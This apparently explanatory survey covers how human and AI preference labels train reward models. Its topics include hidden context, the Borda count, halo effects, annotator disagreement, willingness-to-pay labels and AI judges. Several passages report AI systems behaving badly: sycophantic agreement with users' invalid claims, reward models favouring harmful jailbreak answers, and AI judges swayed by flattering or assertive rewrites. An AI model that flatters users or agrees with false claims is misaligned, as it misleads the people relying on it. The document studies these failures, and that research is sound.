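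This last result is only weak evidence that the extra detail takes no extra effort. The study had just twelve people per group, and the full query contained everything in the version that people found more demanding, plus a description. Participants were also given a reward function, so the study tests whether people can communicate a standard they already know, which is easier than putting their own taste into words. Swapping the weights of two mushrooms is also trivial in a simulation, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the toxicity of two passages of text may be difficult.

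### What stays hidden

Better pairs can expose a preference for length because length is visible in the responses, but they can't help when the cause of a preference lies outside what the learner sees. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an evaluator's judgment but is not an input to the reward model, including who the evaluator is and which instructions they were following.

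Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money.

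Suppose that response A leaves out the grant and response B mentions it. High-income users make up 80% of evaluators and prefer A by 1 unit. The other 20% prefer B by 10 units. The average is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2,

so B is better by 1.2 units on average. But if all users choose the response they prefer, A wins 80% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits that rate perfectly, with A ahead by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. A million more labels would only estimate the 80% more precisely.

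If the low-income users had preferred B by 0.1 units instead of 10, A would have been better on average by 0.78, but every label would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Noisy choices wouldn't reveal that B is better on average in the original example either. If each user chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, A would still win 58% of the time.

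With more than two responses, the outcome follows a voting rule called the *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the pooled labels ranks responses in exactly this order. (The proof assumes unlimited data, a small penalty on large scores, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.)

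The Borda count can differ from a majority vote as well as from the average. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote, but B has the highest Borda count.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

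A beats each of its rivals, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the data, A would come first. The scores of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer happened to include. The rule also gives evaluators a reason to misreport, because a supporter of A could help it by ranking B last, even if they consider C worse.

Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. If it acts like random noise that affects every response equally, as an evaluator's passing lapses of attention might, the learned order generally matches the order of average utilities. Context can distort the ranking when it changes the value of some responses much more than others, as family income does for advice about grants. Average utility also isn't always the right target. It assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both groups, and Siththaranjan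 and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in real data using HH-RLHF, the dataset of chatbot comparisons from the connectivity test. Annotators chose the more helpful response for half of its pairs and the more harmless one for the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which instruction applied to each label.

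The researchers tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but it agreed with annotators about which responses were helpful no more often than chance. A model trained on both sets of labels did so for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. A harmful answer is often the more helpful one in a narrow sense, and this model traded helpfulness against harmlessness in a way nobody had chosen.

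Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, trains on the same labels but gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages are 2 points apart and both spreads are 0.5, the better response wins 99.8% of the time. If one of the spreads is 3, it wins only 74% of the time. A single pair can't distinguish a small gap from a wide spread, but comparisons with other responses can, because a response with a wide spread loses surprisingly often to poor responses and wins surprisingly often against good ones.

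A developer can use the ranges to detect that something is missing. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves. With the bell-curve version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. Another version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions show a clear drop when the labels are combined, but their levels differ so much that a developer could not tell from a single figure whether a dataset has a problem.

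The ranges also let the developer choose cautiously by comparing scores near the bottom of each range instead of averages. A response then ranks high only if it scores well under nearly every standard in the data.

| Model trained on both sets of labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
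| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since both versions did worse than the standard model when the researchers used average scores. Caution suits this case because a harmful answer should lose even if it is helpful, but it would not necessarily suit the college chatbot. If the learner finds that users disagree about responses that mention the Pell Grant, and that most mildly dislike them, the bottom of the range reflects that dislike, and a cautious chatbot leaves the grant out. The developer can learn from the labels that evaluators disagree, but still has to find out who disagrees and what is at stake for them.

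## What evaluators mix into one judgment

Evaluators usually weigh several qualities at once, such as accuracy, length, tone and layout, but a label records only which response they preferred. With thousands of labels, a developer can estimate how much each quality counted by checking how the choices vary with the qualities of the responses.

### What an overall score leaves out

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a single score reflects the errors that developers care about. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models and the rest reference texts from the source datasets. The error rates are out of date because those models are far weaker than the ones in use in 2026, but people probably still judge outputs in much the same way.

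One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten types of error. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

overall score = baseline − w₁ × (refusal) − w₂ × (factual error) − …,

where each error counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A weight estimates how far the score falls when that error appears and the others stay the same. They used a variant called Lasso, which sets weak weights to exactly zero.

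Six of the ten error types received a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt counted for much less. The other four types, including harmful content, were also the rarest, so their zero weights are little evidence that people don't mind them.

The low weight for factual errors could mean that people forgave the errors or didn't notice them. Refusals are easy to spot, but finding a wrong date requires looking it up. Consistent with this, the crowdworkers agreed with one another more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

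### Separate scores are not always separate

An obvious remedy is to ask evaluators to score each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues tested how well this works by showing crowdworkers some responses a model had written for a different prompt. For example, an accurate recipe for sloe gin might appear under a request to summarize a news article. The recipe would be irrelevant to the request but still factually correct.

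The crowdworkers rightly marked such responses as less relevant, and their marks for repetition and refusal did not change. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though the text was the same. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole response, which affects each specific judgment. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It appeared even though the crowdworkers had instructions to judge each criterion separately and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, along with an example of a correct but irrelevant response.

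In a second experiment, the researchers used a hidden instruction to make models write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language, and collected 1,500 outputs. Separate groups judged overall quality, errors and assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

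| Instruction to the model | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends. The cautious responses had the fewest errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they had the most. Training a model on the crowdworkers' accuracy scores would therefore have rewarded the tone with the most errors.

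More assertive outputs were also rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between complexity and perceived quality was 0.53. It is unclear whether assertiveness raises the ratings, since a response may also sound more assertive because it is good. But Cohere's Command 52B earned the same quality scores as other models while sounding less assertive, so high scores don't require a confident tone.

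Adding more criteria to the form does not by itself separate them, and it can change the overall verdict. Crowdworkers who had just checked a response for a list of errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had not seen the list. This helps if the list matches what the developer intends. A developer who wants to know what people value without prompting should ask people who have not seen the list.

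### Finding preferences that nobody listed

A regression on ten chosen errors can't detect influences outside those ten. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step method that finds the influences automatically.

1. **Find how the responses differ.** An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active units. It reduces the differences in a dataset to 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
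2. **Describe each feature in words.** A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
3. **Compare the features with the labels.** For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ))),

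where z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β shows how the feature relates to the choice when both responses are equally long. Without the length term, a preference for long answers could look like a preference for headings, because long answers tend to have more of them. For readability, the researchers convert β into a change in win rate.

The method separates a dataset's *measurable preferences*, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its annotators' *expressed preferences*, which are the differences that predict their labels. If both responses in every pair gave the correct date for the Peace of Westphalia, accuracy about dates would not be measurable, and no amount of labeling would show whether annotators cared about it.

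In two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators started conversations about values. The PRISM team drew responses from 21 models, and the pairs differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. The Community Alignment team had one model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, so these differ more in content. A developer can find and describe such differences without labels, and so can check for the intended variety before paying any annotators.

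Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the results for five of them. The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train Tulu 3, an open model.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists or bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
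| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

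Voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer them when a request is violent or illegal. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture receives contradictory signals about the same behavior. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so the table doesn't show how much evaluators value accuracy when there is a right answer.

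The features explain some datasets much better than others. On average, they achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, but the figure was 93% for LMArena and only 30% for HH-RLHF. An audit of HH-RLHF that checked only these features would miss most of what a reward model can learn from the data.

As a further check, the researchers used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. The method had not been given these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The comparison ignored direction, so praise for a list and a complaint about one both counted as a match. The result shows that annotators were thinking about many of the features, though their stated reasons may not be the real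 ones.

### Reading the correlations

All of these figures are correlations. The penalty for sustainability is the largest in the table, but the annotators were probably rejecting responses that didn't answer the question, rather than expressing hostility to environmental concerns. Most of them (75%) placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found prompts such as a request for ideas about what to wear to a formal event, where one response gave fashion advice and the other recommended renting clothes to protect the environment.

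A reward model may still learn to lower the score of any response that mentions sustainability, including a good answer to a question about sustainable farming. A developer who notices this can add pairs in which the topic is relevant.

In the LMArena data, the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one response declined a toxic request and the other fulfilled it. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that fulfilled it. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 examples with the largest values of this feature and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%). Its scores on other abilities changed by no more than the margin of error.

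This small edit produced a large gain, although the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The edit also changes what the data represents, because a reversed label records what the developer wanted the voter to prefer rather than what the voter preferred.

### Agreement with the user

The preference for responses that agree with the user has received special attention because it can reward false answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on these features predicted evaluators' choices on held-out pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

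Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred, though not always the best. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness. Each feature alone changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, so these were only tendencies.

Evaluators may prefer agreement partly because they fail to see that the user is wrong. In one study, crowdworkers without internet access compared two responses to each of 266 misconceptions, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They were judging responses to someone else's mistaken belief, so they had no views of their own to protect.

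Agreement is also often appropriate, as when a user correctly says that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

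| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement is weaker or absent in the bottom row, where agreement would be a mistake. In Chatbot Arena, the preference is strongest in that row. The overall figures don't show this difference, and they make Chatbot Arena look slightly safer than HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to agree with everyone even from harmless data. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will reward agreement for good reasons.

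### Why evaluators disagree

Pooled results describe an average evaluator. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement between individual annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several judgments per pair. They found conflicting choices in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where the annotators had at most a slight preference. They then read samples of the conflicting pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

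| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
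| Refusals | One way of refusing or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

Mistakes in the responses cause a minority of the disagreements. Most of the rest involve differences on which reasonable people can take either side. When a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one annotator may want six factors to consider and another a short answer. A majority vote treats the dissenting label as noise and so discards a real preference. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues likewise found that annotators as a group strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% leaned the other way.

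### Trade-offs and confusions

Evaluators can still reasonably blend criteria, because someone has to trade them off to judge overall quality. A reader who prefers a clear explanation with a trivial error to an unreadable one with no errors has not made a mistake, and a developer may have asked for exactly that judgment.

Splitting the verdict into stated criteria can even lose information. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) uses 317 million real-world judgments on 2.8 million texts, such as whether a journal accepted a story or a project merged a piece of code. It compares models that saw only programmed checks and scores on written criteria with models that also learned directly from the texts. The checks and criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, math, journalism and law, but less in creative writing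 and peer review. Giving stated criteria more emphasis in a preference model made it lose more of the unstated preference. The researchers tried to remove irrelevant influences, such as the time of day a text was posted, but they don't claim to have shown that what remains is expert judgment.

In a legitimate trade-off, the evaluator perceives each quality correctly and decides how much it should count. In a confusion of criteria, one quality distorts the perception of another. The two can produce identical labels. Let a stand for a response's accuracy and k for its confidence, and consider two evaluators:

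- Ana values both. Her score is 2a + k.
- Ben values only accuracy, but overestimates it by half a point for every point of confidence. His score is 2(a + 0.5k), which is also 2a + k.

Ana and Ben would choose the same response in every pair, so no regression on their choices could tell them apart. If the form showed each of them a reliable fact-check, Ana's score would stay at 2a + k, because she likes a confident tone for its own sake, while Ben's would become 2a. A developer can therefore detect a confusion by correcting what the evaluator perceives and seeing whether the choice changes.

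*Search Arena* (2025) relates votes on chatbots that search the web to the number of citations that support the claim they accompany and the number that are irrelevant to it. The coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An irrelevant citation is of little use to a reader, so voters probably took the presence of a source as a sign of support. The people who judged answers about scientific literature for *SciArena* (2025) clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. They were also less swayed by length, with a coefficient of 0.14 against 0.33 in *Search Arena*. People who know how to use citations may well be less impressed by irrelevant ones, although the two studies also used different tasks.

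Fact-checking would not change every preference that developers don't want. An LMArena voter who picks an explicit story over a refusal knows what they are choosing, but their trade-off conflicts with the developer's intent. The developer can address this by changing the instructions, using different evaluators or getting new labels.

### Auditing a dataset

A developer can combine these methods to examine their own data.

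1. **Write down the intent first.** List the qualities that should count, those that should not, and those on which evaluators may follow their own taste. After seeing the results, it is tempting to explain every pattern as something the evaluators were entitled to want.

2. **Check what the pairs can measure.** Describe how the responses differ before looking at the labels. If accuracy is on the list but hardly varies within pairs, collect different pairs.

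3. **Relate the differences to the choices.** Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, provide an open-source toolkit for this. A language model marks which response shows more of a trait, and the toolkit multiplies its agreement with the human choices, beyond chance, by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. On Chatbot Arena data, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Rare traits need a lot of data. Estimating a win rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 pairs that differ in the trait, and if only 9% of pairs do, the dataset needs about 12,000.

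4. **Control for what comes along with a trait.** Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. Besides length and content, their regression adjusts for which models wrote the responses, so that the habits of a popular model don't pass for preferences. Researchers turned out to favor a wider range of sources but fewer citations in total. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in range raised the win rate by 1.8 points, and one in number lowered it by 3.5.

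5. **Break the results down.** Compare valid with invalid claims, and one group of evaluators with another. In MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues measured a link between verbosity and choice of 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert annotators, 0.37 for both sets of non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Language models that stand in for people need the same check. The four that Hou and colleagues tested favored a wide range of sources about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did.

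6. **Read the pairs behind each large effect.** Look at examples where the trait is strong and ask whether it was relevant to the prompt. This is how a dislike of off-topic advice becomes distinguishable from a dislike of sustainability.

7. **Test for confusion.** Put some responses under the wrong prompt and see whether their accuracy scores fall. Have experts check a sample of facts, then ask evaluators to judge the same pairs again with the results in view.

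8. **Choose a remedy that fits the cause.** Fact-checks help against confusion, and new pairs help when a trait is rewarded only because of what accompanies it. If the evaluators applied a different standard, rewrite the instructions or relabel the affected pairs, and record which labels state the developer's view. Where people merely differ in taste, keep the individual labels. Then repeat the audit on the revised data, and test the reward model as well, since it can exaggerate a tendency that is weak in the labels.

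## Asking how good a response is, or how much better

A developer can audit comparisons to estimate how often evaluators choose accuracy over style, but not how much better they think the more accurate response is. To learn that, the developer has to ask evaluators to rate each response or say how strongly they prefer one to the other.

### Why counting wins can pick the wrong model

Training rarely improves every response at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended up with a higher loss than they started with. Comparisons provide little guidance about when improving some responses is worth making others worse.

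Their example has three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes. On the other two prompts, B has slightly better style. Suppose avoiding the error is worth 100 units to the developer and each improvement in style is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6 units. The training data records only which model won each comparison, not by how much.

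Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the best model that training could reach. The proof needs just two models and two prompts, such as a request for a drug dose and a request for a wedding toast.

1. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, and Model 2 writes the better toast.
2. A hospital and a speechwriting service agree on both of these judgments. But the hospital cares more about the dose, so it should get Model 1, and the speechwriters should get Model 2.
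3. Evaluators working for either customer would produce exactly the same labels.
4. An algorithm that sees only the labels has to return the same model to both customers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

More labels don't help, since the third step holds for any number of them.

The Bradley-Terry model converts win rates into gaps between scores. Whitfill and Slocum object that a win rate measures how widely people agree, not how important the improvement is. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would assign both improvements the same gap. Most pairs in real datasets also have only one label, so there is no win rate to convert.

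The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores makes it impossible to compare single responses across prompts. It doesn't affect the comparison between two models' totals, because adding 50 to every score for the medical question raises both totals by 50. The developer does need a common unit, so that a one-point gain on the medical question is worth as much as a one-point gain in style.

### Putting a price on an improvement

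Ordinary ratings don't provide that unit, because the step from 1 to 2 need not be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Whitfill and Slocum use money instead. They ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, which economists call *willingness to pay*. The reward model then minimizes

loss = (r(B) − r(A) − w)²,

where w is the amount an annotator would pay to get B instead of A. If w is 5, the loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 5, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The same change works for DPO. With enough amounts to cover every prompt and response, Whitfill and Slocum prove, this method always selects the best reachable model.

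Five annotators provided more than 25,000 amounts for pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. They estimated, without being timed, that each label took about 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In one pair with a high value (6.34), one response explained common data structures and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family", and one was a little more formal and informative.

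To check that the amounts contained more than noise, the researchers trained one model on the amounts and another on the order alone, then had both predict amounts they had not seen. The first model's squared error was 56% lower. Some of that difference may come from the units, since only the first model had trained on the same kind of number it was predicting, but purely random amounts would not have helped it.

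The researchers then tested whether training on the amounts leads to better models. In the most direct test, they blended two models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge each model as a whole. In 90.3% of 401 trials, training on the amounts favored the model that the annotator preferred, compared with 83.3% for standard DPO. The whole difference came from 48 trials in which the two methods favored different models.

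In a simulation, a reward model supplied exact preference strengths. Training on these strengths produced a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and got further in 2,000 steps than DPO did in more than 14,000. This is a best case, because people don't supply exact strengths. The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on the real strengths.

| Measure | DPO on order alone | DPO on amounts |
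|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on the amounts barely changed how often the model favored the right response, but it changed which pairs the model got right. The model did better on pairs with large amounts and worse on style, which is the trade-off that training on the amounts should produce. With or without the amounts, the model agreed with annotators only slightly more often than chance.

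Money values rest on several assumptions. Nobody in the study paid, and people may name amounts they would not hand over. The method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. The researchers put the annotators on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's answers. This removes differences caused by income or habits with numbers, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care. An annotator who prices a correction to medical advice also has to imagine what the advice is worth to a stranger.

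### What unlimited comparisons can still miss

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much performance training can lose by using only comparisons. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies learned in earlier training, such as answering directly or checking each step. Further training changes only which strategy the model applies to which prompts. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for some prompts that would benefit from different ones.

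The paper's smallest example has three strategies and three queries that the model can't tell apart. The table gives a number for how useful each answer is.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

C is the best choice overall, although it doesn't give the best answer to any query. Evaluators prefer A to C on the first two queries and C to A on the third. Standard RLHF ranks strategies by their Borda count, as explained in the section on further comparisons, so it selects A.

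A different algorithm would not solve the problem, because the labels can't distinguish a strategy that is nearly as good everywhere from one that is mediocre everywhere. If C's answers were worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, every comparison would come out the same way, but C's total would be only 1.3 and A would be the right choice.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any starting model and any training algorithm, even with unlimited comparisons and evaluators who never make mistakes. There is always some goal for which the trained model is worse than the best reachable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With four times as many strategies, this lower bound doubles. The result describes a worst case, and a typical chatbot may lose much less.

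Evaluators' mistakes can help a learner estimate how much better one response is than another. If evaluators' choices follow the standard Bradley-Terry formula, an algorithm can infer the size of the gaps in usefulness from the win rates and find the best strategy. But the developer has to know that the formula holds. Zhao and colleagues show that under a variant, in which the chance of winning is proportional to usefulness, the loss can still grow with the number of strategies.

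They suggest that strategy C resembles *backtracking*, in which a model stops to question and correct its own work. Backtracking lengthens answers to easy questions without improving them, but it lets the model solve some hard questions it would otherwise get wrong. For each of 50 math and reasoning questions, they selected two correct responses, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro stand in for an annotator. It chose the direct response in a large majority of cases. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct, and it becomes harmful only if training discourages backtracking on questions where the direct approach would fail. Developers can avoid this in mathematics by checking the final answers, but they can't do the same for a travel plan or a research report, which has no single correct answer to check against.

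### When the order is enough

Comparisons are still useful despite these results. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Suppose a chatbot writes three answers to one question and delivers the one with the highest score. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as scores of 300, 2 and 1. Errors in the size of the gaps don't matter as long as the best answer has the highest score.

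Sun and colleagues therefore see no need for the Bradley-Terry formula either. A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response is a winner or a loser, and use the classifier's output as the score.

Their argument is right for picking the best answer to one prompt, but it doesn't cover the case in which a better answer to one prompt makes answers to others worse. Which model is better then depends on the size of the gaps between answers. The size also matters in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and the penalty's weight, β, is 1. The ideal policy gives the better response 73% of the time if their scores differ by one point and 95% of the time if they differ by three, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

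### Scores and verdicts from AI judges

Numbers help only if evaluators can supply them reliably. Two recent studies tested this with language models as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models judge pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench, a standard chatbot test. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. After the rewrite, the judges reversed about 35% of their pairwise verdicts. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the order reversed in only 9% of cases.

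A second experiment suggests why. The researchers wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs", and told the judges to consider only those rules. When both responses followed every rule, the judges gave them equal scores 85 to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, the same judges declared a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties. They apparently chose a winner based on something other than the rules.

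Tripathi and colleagues tested whether scores are stable only because they are too coarse to register differences, as they would be if a judge gave every response a 6. They made some responses break one, two or three of the rules, and also made them more assertive. The scores still ranked the response that followed the rules first about as often as before, but the pairwise verdicts became much less accurate, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two rules. So the scores did register real differences, at least when a judge could count the violations. Tact would be harder to score this way.

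In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared the responses in 29 closely matched pairs, 50 times per pair, and also scored each response 50 times. On average, only 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. Yet the average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A developer who collected one verdict per pair would have recorded clear winners in many pairs whose responses the judges scored almost the same.

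But a single score was also noisy, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points in either direction. That is several times the typical difference between the responses, so scoring each response once would be a poor way to find the better one. Repetition helped. The majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. Setting the judges to answer as predictably as possible also reduced the share of dissenting verdicts, to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

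### Ratings and choices from people

Neither study tested human evaluators, whose scores have their own problems. Tripathi and colleagues point out that raters may differ over what makes a response good and over how to turn quality into a number. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that one annotator's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on a seven-point scale. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, so a one-point difference was large compared with the range annotators mostly used.

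The same study collected pairwise choices independently of the ratings and allowed annotators to answer "equal". The researchers then compared the choice in each of 500 pairs with the response the ratings favored.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choice agreed | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They favored opposite responses | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices thus disagreed in about 59% of pairs, but outright reversals were much less common. Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, counting half a match when one was a tie and the other picked a winner, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time.

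Some evidence also suggests that the form of the question matters. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. People judged the selected responses against those of a reference model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate.

| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
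|---|---|---|
| By ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |
| By choices | +5.3 | +11.2 |

Each reward model did better than the other when evaluated with the form of feedback it was trained on. The difference is small in the first row and substantial in the second. A developer who trains and evaluates with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement.

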